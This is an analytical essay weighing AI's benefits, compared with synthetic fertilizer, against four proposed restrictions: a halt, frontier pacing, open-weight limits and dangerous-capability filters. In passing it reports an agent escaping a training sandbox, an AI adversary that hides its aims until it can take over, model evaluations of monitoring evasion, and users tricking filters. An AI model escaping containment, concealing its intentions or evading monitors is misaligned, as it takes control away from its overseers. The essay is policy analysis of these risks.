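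Amodei also has a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is leading that competition. The company is also preparing to sell shares to the public and talking of a potential market of $30 trillion. A leading company may gain from rules that slow its rivals, and a company selling shares gains when people expect great things from its product. Amodei may still be right, but an assessor shouldn't count the cures as benefits on his word alone.

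### What researchers have measured

Claims about AI's benefits can be sorted by the evidence behind them. A benefit is measured if somebody has compared people who had AI with people who didn't. It is a forecast if somebody expects it by a certain date and could be proved wrong, and a hope if it is neither measured nor forecast.

AI's benefits have to be measured against whatever people would otherwise have used. Suppose two similar schools teach maths with the same online lessons, and one of them adds an AI tutor. Scores rise by 10 points with the tutor and by 9 without it. Someone looking only at the first school might credit AI with all 10 points, although the tutor added just one. Scores could even fall if students let the tutor do work they would have learned from, so students liking the tutor is weak evidence that it helps them learn.

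In software, a large change in how people work may bring users a much smaller benefit. AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, according to Amodei, but users benefit only from finished programs. Code is a little like the nitrogen farmers spread on a field, most of which nobody eats. If a company writes twice as much code but releases only a fifth more software, its customers get only a fifth more to choose from, and they gain nothing from releases they don't want.

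The evidence of a benefit is more direct for finding security flaws. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor report that Google added language models to its tools for testing open-source software and found potential flaws more effectively than with traditional methods. They don't say how much more effectively, or how much damage this prevented.

In medicine, one early test is rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the molecule. A trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 followed 71 patients in China for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day and fell by 20 millilitres in those taking a placebo, but each of these groups had fewer than 20 people. Several other promising drugs for this disease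 have failed in Phase 3, the large trials that usually decide whether regulators approve a drug. Even if rentosertib succeeds, its benefit will be the improvement over older drugs that already slow the scarring.

National statistics show no great change from AI so far. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute cites the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American economic growth has been about average and unemployment below 5%. This is weaker evidence against a large benefit than it seems, because a technology can be very useful even if spending on it is a small share of the economy. Farmers use about 107 million tons of synthetic nitrogen a year, which would cost around $107 billion at $1,000 a ton. That is about 0.1% of the world's economic output, yet synthetic nitrogen supplies about half of people's protein.

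| Benefit | Status | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding security flaws in software | Observed, but without figures | Google's experience with its testing tools |
| A new drug for lung scarring | Measured on a small scale | One trial of 71 patients over twelve weeks |
| Cures for most major diseases in 5–10 years | Forecast | Amodei's judgement |
| An end to ageing | Hope | No treatment in people so far |

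### Setting AI beside nitrogen

| Question | Synthetic nitrogen | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the benefit observed or predicted? | Observed, in field trials and harvests | A small part observed, most of it predicted |
| Do lives already depend on it? | Yes, probably billions | Few so far |
| Are there substitutes? | None for nitrogen itself, and legumes and manure could replace only part of the synthetic supply | Often: people, older software and other AI models |
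| Who receives it? | Nearly everyone who eats, though the poorest farmers use little | Mainly companies and people able to use it well, and perhaps patients later |

The second row matters most. When Sri Lanka's farmers lost most of their fertilizer, the rice harvest fell by about a third. If every AI model stopped working tomorrow, programmers would slow down, some businesses would fail and many people would be annoyed, but farmers could still grow food and hospitals could still treat nearly all their patients. That could change quickly. Patel expects AI to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, and a society like that couldn't switch off its AI, just as today's society couldn't give up fertilizer.

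AI today is closer to ammonia in 1919 than to ammonia in 2000, because its direct benefit is modest and expectations for it are very large. Crookes's expectations for nitrogen were far too small, which is a reason not to dismiss the forecasts for AI. But people remember Crookes because synthetic nitrogen succeeded, and they have mostly forgotten those who made similar forecasts about inventions that came to little. His one success is therefore almost no evidence of how often such forecasts come true.

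The availability of substitutes also depends on how widely a rule applies. If a government blocks one company's newest model, customers can use the previous version or a competitor's. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, so blocking a single model delays the public's access to its improvements by roughly that long. A rule that holds back every company at once removes that substitute, so the public loses more.

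Nitrogen fertilizer benefits even people who have never heard of it by making bread cheaper. A cure found with AI might spread in the same way once it is cheap. For now, the people who gain most from AI are probably those who already have computers, skills or good schooling.

How large would AI's benefit have to become to match that of fertilizer? One way to compare them is in years of life. If fertilizer keeps a billion people alive who would otherwise be dead, it provides a billion years of life every year. AI would provide as many if

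deaths prevented per year × years of life gained per death prevented = 1 billion

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) cites about 170,000 deaths a day to show what the world risks by doing without advanced AI. That comes to 62 million deaths a year. The table shows how many extra years AI would have to give each person it saved to match fertilizer's benefit. Nobody knows how many people would die without fertilizer, so the rows cover a wide range, up to all 3.8 billion people it feeds.

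| People whom fertilizer keeps alive | Years needed if AI prevents every death | Years needed if AI prevents a quarter of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 61 | 245 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 64 |
| 200 million | 3 | 13 |

The bottom row is within reach of very good medicine, since preventing a quarter of deaths and giving each person 13 more years would be like curing most cancer and a good deal of heart disease. The top row would require an end to ageing. So anyone who says that AI will do as much good as fertilizer either thinks that far fewer than 3.8 billion people would die without fertilizer, or expects AI to make people live much longer than anyone has yet. (Wealth, knowledge and less tedious work also count in AI's favour, as cheap meat does in fertilizer's, but they are harder to put on the same scale.)

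### Does delay cost lives?

If AI will one day prevent deaths, delaying it means some people will die who could have lived. Bostrom has made this argument most fully. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a risky operation and a slow decline. He begins with a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it.

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once, with probability x, or reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 years more. Building it raises life expectancy if:

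(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any x below about 97%. The striking result comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years, which is a hope. With a life expectancy of L years after superintelligence, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/L:

| Life expectancy after superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk of killing everyone |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 33% |
| 45 years | 11% |
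| 41 years | 2% |

Bostrom considers both 60 and 1,400 years. The last two rows apply his formula to smaller gains, like those a few good new medicines might bring.

People can usually delay AI without giving it up, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research makes AI less dangerous each year. For most of the values he tries, the best delay is less than ten years, and often it is zero. He suggests moving quickly to the point where companies could build superintelligence, then pausing briefly before fully deploying it. His argument for speed therefore still allows for a restriction, although he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

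The calculation counts only people alive now and gives no weight to later generations, who would lose everything in a permanent catastrophe. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the paper assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, says he would not endorse the paper's standpoint all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a sensible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he turns 65, finds the case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

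Bostrom's simplest assumptions also make waiting look more deadly than it is. He treats the yearly chance of dying as constant, and a constant chance that leaves people 40 years on average is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. But 62 million deaths among eight billion people is only about 0.8% a year. (The rate for people alive today would rise as they aged.)

This gap can change whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose one more year of safety work would cut the risk that superintelligence kills everyone from 20% to 18%. Launching now gives each person an 80% chance of living to enjoy it. If 2.5% of people die during the extra year, waiting gives 82% × 97.5%, or almost exactly 80%, so the delay gains nothing. If 0.8% die, waiting gives 82% × 99.2%, or 81.3%, so the delay is worth it.

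Most proposed restrictions would delay only some of AI's benefits, and by less than a year. A rough estimate of the cost needs three numbers:

lives lost = deaths a year that AI would prevent × years of delay × share of the benefit actually delayed

Suppose a rule delays all new frontier models by six months. If AI will eventually prevent one death in ten, or 6.2 million a year, and the rule delays only a fifth of that benefit by six months, then 6.2 million × 0.5 × 0.2, or 620,000, people die whom AI would otherwise have saved. Nobody has measured the one in ten or the fifth, and the result is proportional to both.

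| Assumptions | Lives lost to a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents every death, and all of the benefit waits | 31 million |
| AI prevents one death in ten, and all of the benefit waits | 3.1 million |
| AI prevents one death in ten, and a fifth of the benefit waits | 620,000 |
| AI prevents one death in ten, and a fiftieth of the benefit waits | 62,000 |

The share can be well below 100% because researchers can keep using the models they already have, and scientists would find some of the same cures without the newest ones. Slow drug approval may reduce it too, but not by making up for late discoveries. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. If every candidate takes eight years, one that researchers discover six months late still reaches patients six months late.

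Slower AI progress does less harm when drugs are already queuing for approval. Amodei expects AI to produce so many drug candidates that they overload regulators. Suppose regulators can review 60 drugs a year and AI supplies 100. If slower AI progress cuts the supply to 80, regulators still review 60, and patients lose only to the extent that those 60 are worse. Faster approval would then save more lives than faster AI. Amodei therefore worries more that regulation will delay AI's benefits in fields such as medicine than that it will fail to address the risks there.

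Losing 620,000 lives would still be worse than the death toll of most wars, so defenders of AI are right to insist that a delay would leave people to die. Those deaths have to be weighed against the lives that the delay might save. If the danger is a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people, a six-month delay that leads to 620,000 deaths saves as many lives as it loses, on average, when it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by about 1 in 13,000. If the delay leads to 31 million deaths, it has to lower the probability by about 1 in 260.

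## Judging which AI restrictions the benefit argument defeats

Restrictions on AI vary as widely as restrictions on fertilizer, which could range from closing an ammonia plant to asking a farmer for identification. Much of the debate in late 2026 concerns four of them: a halt to all AI development, a slower pace for frontier models (the most capable at any given time), limits on releasing the most capable open-weight models (which anyone can download, run and modify), and filters on dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Each would remove a different part of AI's benefit, so the benefit argument could defeat one and have no bearing on another.

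### Why an AI agent is not like a bag of fertilizer

Ammonium nitrate can explode by accident, but only a person can turn it into a weapon. Controls on it can therefore concentrate on people, with sellers checking who is buying and police looking for bomb-makers. Companies now run AI models as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, choosing each step and operating other software. An agent can do damage that nobody asked for, and checking the customer does not prevent such damage.

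In September 2026 OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Because the escape happened during training, no rule about who may buy or download a model could have prevented it, and controls on this kind of harm have to operate inside the company.

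An agent might also conceal what it is doing, which affects how soon governments need to act. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that people hate paying to prepare for a disaster but react strongly, even too strongly, once a small one has happened. He therefore thinks campaigners should press for early action only where waiting for the first warning would be too late. That includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because a capable adversary would try to reveal nothing until it was ready to win, but not criminal hacking, because governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. This test is close to the fifth of the six questions, which asks whether people would notice the harm in time.

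The clearest evidence of dangerous ability comes from computer security. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two of OpenAI's models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model had never managed it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave them some extra access at the start, and the network had no defenders, which real attackers would usually face. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do, but it doesn't measure how often anyone uses them this way.

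Figures on software flaws are better evidence about actual attacks. By mid-November, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, much the same share as before, which implies that the number they exploit has roughly doubled, from about 700 to 1,400. But defenders can fix a flaw once they know about it, and people would have found some of these flaws without AI.

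The table puts the six questions to the four restrictions, with "for" and "against" used as before.

| Question | General halt | Slower pace at the frontier | Limits on the most capable open weights | Filters and vetted access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the benefit depend on it? | Against: most of the expected benefit comes from future models | For: people keep today's models and get better ones a little later | Mixed: most users can do without the weights, but some can't | For: few people need help with dangerous methods |
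| Are there substitutes? | Mixed: today's models can still help with medicine and software | For: today's models fill much of the gap | Mixed: closed models do the same work, but their makers control them | For: vetted users keep their access |
| Can someone block the harm downstream? | Mixed: people can repair software, but may not be able to stop a capable agent | Mixed: for the same reason | Mixed: DNA suppliers can screen orders, but nobody can recall the weights | Mixed: screening and repairs help, but not everywhere |
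| Is the worst harm recoverable? | For: a takeover by AI would not be | For: for the same reason | Mixed: most attacks are, but losing control of a model might not be | Mixed: most attacks are, but an engineered pandemic could be far worse |
| Would harm show itself in time? | For: a takeover might come without warning | For: for the same reason | Mixed: hacking would, but the first serious biological attack might be a large one | Mixed: for the same reason |
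| Would the restriction work? | Against: it needs at least the United States and China to agree | Mixed: companies can slow down, but nobody has a reliable measure of how fast they are going | Mixed: it affects only future releases, and the best open models are Chinese | Mixed: users get round some filters, and open models catch up |

### A halt to AI development

Some researchers think that slowing down is not enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the AI industry to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog, somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He saw Amodei's call in September for a slower pace as an offer to drive at 50, and the concrete steps that followed in November as an offer to drive at 85. He thinks the only sensible thing is to stop the car. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also wants companies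 to pause until they are much better at security and at making AI do what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

An indefinite halt is the AI restriction most like closing every ammonia plant. People would keep today's models but lose the cures and growth they expect from later ones. The table is based on the same assumption as the earlier estimate of the harm from delay, that future AI would prevent 6.2 million deaths a year. It shows how many of those deaths would occur during a delay, and how much the delay would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people to save as many lives in expectation.

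| How long the whole benefit waits | Lives lost | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe that would offset them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 51,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 126 days | 2.1 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 2 years | 12 million | 1 in 650 |
| 10 years | 62 million | 1 in 130 |
| 100 years | 620 million | 1 in 13 |

The last row overstates the case against a halt, because the table leaves out later generations. Even taken at face value, the row doesn't refute someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 1 in 13. Such a person can agree that AI's benefits would be enormous and still favor a halt.

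The stronger objection to a permanent halt is that a temporary one could prevent almost the same harm. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control advanced AI, a halt of that length would lead to 62 million deaths. Extending it by ninety years would add 558 million deaths and prevent little further harm. So the size of the benefit defeats a permanent halt, but not one that lasts until people can control what they build. Supporters of an open-ended halt can answer that nobody knows when that will be, and that once a halt has an end date, companies will find reasons to declare the problem solved.

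Rivalry between countries would make AI hard to restrict even if it had no civilian uses. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to a passage of his essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. If only the American companies stopped, Chinese companies could catch up within a year and continue, so the halt would prevent very little. France reasoned similarly about ammonia in 1919, when it wanted its own supply of explosives more than it wanted Germany's plants closed.

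Supporters of a halt also have a reply to this. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate a slowdown that covers both countries. If China were determined to race, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so on this view a deal is probably necessary.

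Nobody can yet verify such a deal. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. The statement asks for the option to slow down, not an immediate slowdown, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

### Pausing or slowing the frontier

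On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy. It has also moved more than 100 technical employees to work focused on alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Customers can still use the models already on sale, so the delay only makes them wait at least six weeks longer for a better one.

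The delay may not postpone much danger either. Lifland's modelling suggests that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run is on hold. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both views can be right, since six weeks may be a large part of one company's lead and still hardly slow the industry.

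Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a new frontier model to help build the next one. He wants to prevent AI from improving itself in a loop that people no longer control. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland both estimated the effect if companies kept to such a wait throughout the coming acceleration:

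| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research (Lifland) | AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence arrives (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | – |

Repeating a wait over several generations of models adds little total delay, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates rely on the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress will speed up, so their similarity doesn't confirm that model. If the estimates are roughly right, none of these measures would provide the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

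The same estimates also limit how much harm the measures could do. If six weeks without pretraining postpones dangerous abilities by three days, it probably doesn't postpone useful ones by much more, since they come from the same research. In the table of lives lost to waiting, at most 51,000 lives are lost in three days. Six weeks of better security and alignment work would offset that loss if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 160,000. That is a small reduction, though nobody can measure whether Anthropic's six weeks will achieve it.

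The number of days a model is postponed also doesn't fully measure what a delay prevents. Amodei argues that AI's danger depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models, and objects to treating it as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. If so, a company that uses the time well could make its next model safer even if the model arrives on almost the same date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is reasonable, because a delay helps only if researchers know how to use it.

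### Measuring how fast AI is improving

A shared limit on AI's abilities requires a way to measure them. On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives keeping people in control as the company's reason both for building AI and for limiting it. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if they didn't.

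OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

perplexity = e^loss, where loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next word)

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. (Models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity for every company's models.

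Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published the company's own record of pretraining loss. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It measures only pretraining, and models also learn a great deal from reinforcement learning, a second stage in which they practise tasks such as writing code and get feedback on the results. The scores below, from a combined measure of ability, come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's reply, and from Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

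| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set just below o3's loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has found evidence that faulty practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

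A company could also make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, because ordinary text contains Zs, and so could comply with the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan would also measure a model's overall ability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

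These problems all concern whether a limit would work, which doesn't depend on how much good AI does. The size of the benefit therefore weakens the case for pacing only a little, and even less if the delay is short. The danger of falling behind is a better argument against pacing, because a careful company or country that slows down may hand the lead to a careless one.

Critics from the other side think voluntary promises are worth little. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that bank regulators have an effect because governments can impose serious penalties, while nobody can punish Anthropic for ignoring the outside monitors it has invited in.

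Pacing AI through a common ceiling could shrink the leading companies' advantage rather than entrench it, as some people fear, because companies below the ceiling could catch up while the leaders waited. OpenAI itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. But a rival country could catch up in the same way, so the same rule cannot both stop one company from dominating and keep that country behind.

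### Limiting the release of open-weight models

Alexander describes the stakes of open weights as the difference between free yeomen and corporate serfs. People who download a model own it, while users of a closed model depend on a company that can change the terms or withdraw it. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, and small firms can adapt one they could never afford to train.

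The same freedom creates the danger, because a user can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and its maker cannot detect this or recall the model.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a US government report that President Biden had ordered, weighed these benefits and risks. It counts a risk against open weights only if it is marginal, which means that it has to meet three conditions:

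- It is greater than the risk from the same kind of model with closed weights.
- It is greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines or smaller models.
- It comes from future releases, over and above the models that people can already download.

The report counts benefits the same way, so it applies the rule this comparison used for fertilizer. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, watch how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and prepare to act.

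The third condition can miss harm that accumulates across releases. Suppose ten companies in turn each release a model that adds 10,000 expected deaths a year. No single model adds much to what is already available, but together they add 100,000 expected deaths a year. The NTIA partly anticipates this by warning that one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to release another.

Policy has mostly favoured openness since then. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and that July his administration's AI plan encouraged companies to release open-weight models. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, have since signed a letter supporting such models. Alexander reports that some officials are hostile because the best open models are Chinese, but they have not explicitly asked for a full ban. The strongest American intervention has been against closed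 models. In June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to the commentator Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*.

The evidence on AI's risks has changed faster than the policy. In 2024 the NTIA said that no model gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could already get from the internet. Less than a year later, Anthropic could not rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would give people with only basic scientific training significant help with such weapons.

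Soon after that, one AI safety researcher estimated that open models able to help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only well-guarded closed models had that ability. Most of that figure comes from a small chance of a huge disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, so raising the yearly probability of a similar pandemic by 0.1 percentage points adds 30,000 expected deaths a year. The researcher thought the real increase would be somewhat larger. The estimate depends heavily on how many competent attackers there are, which nobody knows.

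The researcher also compared the damage with the economic benefit. At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths a year would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, or about 0.1% to 1% of the world economy. AI as a whole might well add that much, but the relevant benefit is only what open release adds over releasing the same model in closed form. The researcher doubted that this extra benefit was as large.

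Even so, the researcher would not campaign against releasing such models, because openness might reduce a greater danger. Open weights let academics retrain a model and study its inner workings, and let the public see what AI can do. Both could make people less likely to lose control of much more powerful AI later, a risk the researcher put at roughly 30%. A year of open releases would offset 100,000 deaths if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 1 in 80,000.

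A critic replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open models and did most of their work on much smaller ones. If that is still true, limiting only the most capable models would preserve most of this benefit. The researcher also made an exception for models that speed up AI research by about half or that can survive and copy themselves without human help. By July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* was reporting that leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research. Alexander puts the best open models about six months behind the best closed ones, so the exception may soon apply to open models.

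Alexander himself would wait before restricting AI. Most bioterrorists have been very bad at carrying out attacks, and the median attack by people not working for a government has killed nobody. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, so the first AI-assisted attack would probably be small, and governments would then ban everything in a panic. He acknowledges that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no small attack before AI makes much deadlier ones possible.

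Waiting is also a problem because a ban after the first attack cannot recall the models already in circulation. If the help that open models give an attacker doubles every four months, and the ban comes a year after the release of the model used in the first attack, people will by then have downloaded models eight times as helpful as that one. This matters more for diseases, where vaccines take months to make and distribute, than for hacking, where companies can repair their software.

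The size of AI's total benefit is nearly irrelevant to whether open weights should be limited, because people could still use closed models and smaller open ones. The particular value of openness does weaken the case for limits, above all because open weights protect against a few companies or governments controlling a technology that everyone depends on, which closed models can't do. This value probably justifies waiting to limit models that could help with hacking. The case for acting before release is stronger for models that could help an amateur start a pandemic or could operate beyond anyone's control, since the first warning could come too late.

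Rivalry with China further weakens the case for a limit, at least for a country acting alone. An American limit wouldn't apply to Chinese models, and users who wanted open weights would download those models instead. A limit would still help if American models were the first to gain a dangerous ability, but only until Chinese models caught up.

### Filtering dangerous abilities

Companies can also leave a closed model available to everyone and block only the most dangerous requests, such as detailed help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a network. People with a professional reason can apply for fuller access, much as a farmer can buy concentrated ammonium nitrate by showing identification. Checking the applicant shows whether someone looking for flaws in software works for the company that wrote it or is a thief, which the request alone cannot show.

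Filters still get in the way of honest users. Alexander complains that Anthropic's Claude Fable would quickly seize up when he asked it about biology, although it now handles such questions slightly more gracefully. Suppose a million people a month ask a model about biology and 100 of them mean harm. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and 1% of everyone else blocks 90 attackers and about 10,000 honest users. If nine in ten of those honest users can get vetted access, about 1,000 still go without, or 0.1% of the model's biology users. They lose only the answers to the blocked questions.

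The size of AI's benefit is irrelevant here. AI might one day cure every disease, but that wouldn't make it more harmful to refuse a stranger instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The relevant harm is the work lost when the filter mistakenly blocks biologists and security engineers. A clumsy filter can block a lot of this work, which is a reason to improve the filter and speed up the vetting.

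The limits on what filters can prevent are more serious. Skilled users sometimes trick a model into answering, and attackers can lie to get vetted, as bombers have lied to buy chemicals. Filters on customers' requests also don't stop an agent from causing trouble inside the company that is training it. Once an open model has the same ability, attackers can use that instead. If Alexander's estimate of the gap between closed and open models is right, a filter on the best closed model delays attackers by about six months. Software companies can use the same model during those months to find and fix flaws in their software before criminals have anything as good. The delay is much less useful against a disease, unless governments also make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

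The filters and the restriction on open weights depend on each other. The estimate of 100,000 deaths a year assumes that closed models have good safeguards. Without those safeguards, keeping the weights closed would prevent far fewer of those deaths.

Opponents of vetting can fairly object that it gives AI companies power over who may do research. A university in Boston will probably pass more easily than an independent researcher in Lagos, and a company could refuse access to someone who wants to expose its mistakes. Network defenders need these abilities too, because they must test their systems against the tools attackers will use. A government could reduce the problem by publishing the criteria and letting people appeal to someone outside the company, much as the EU's fertilizer rules define who counts as a professional instead of leaving that to each shop.
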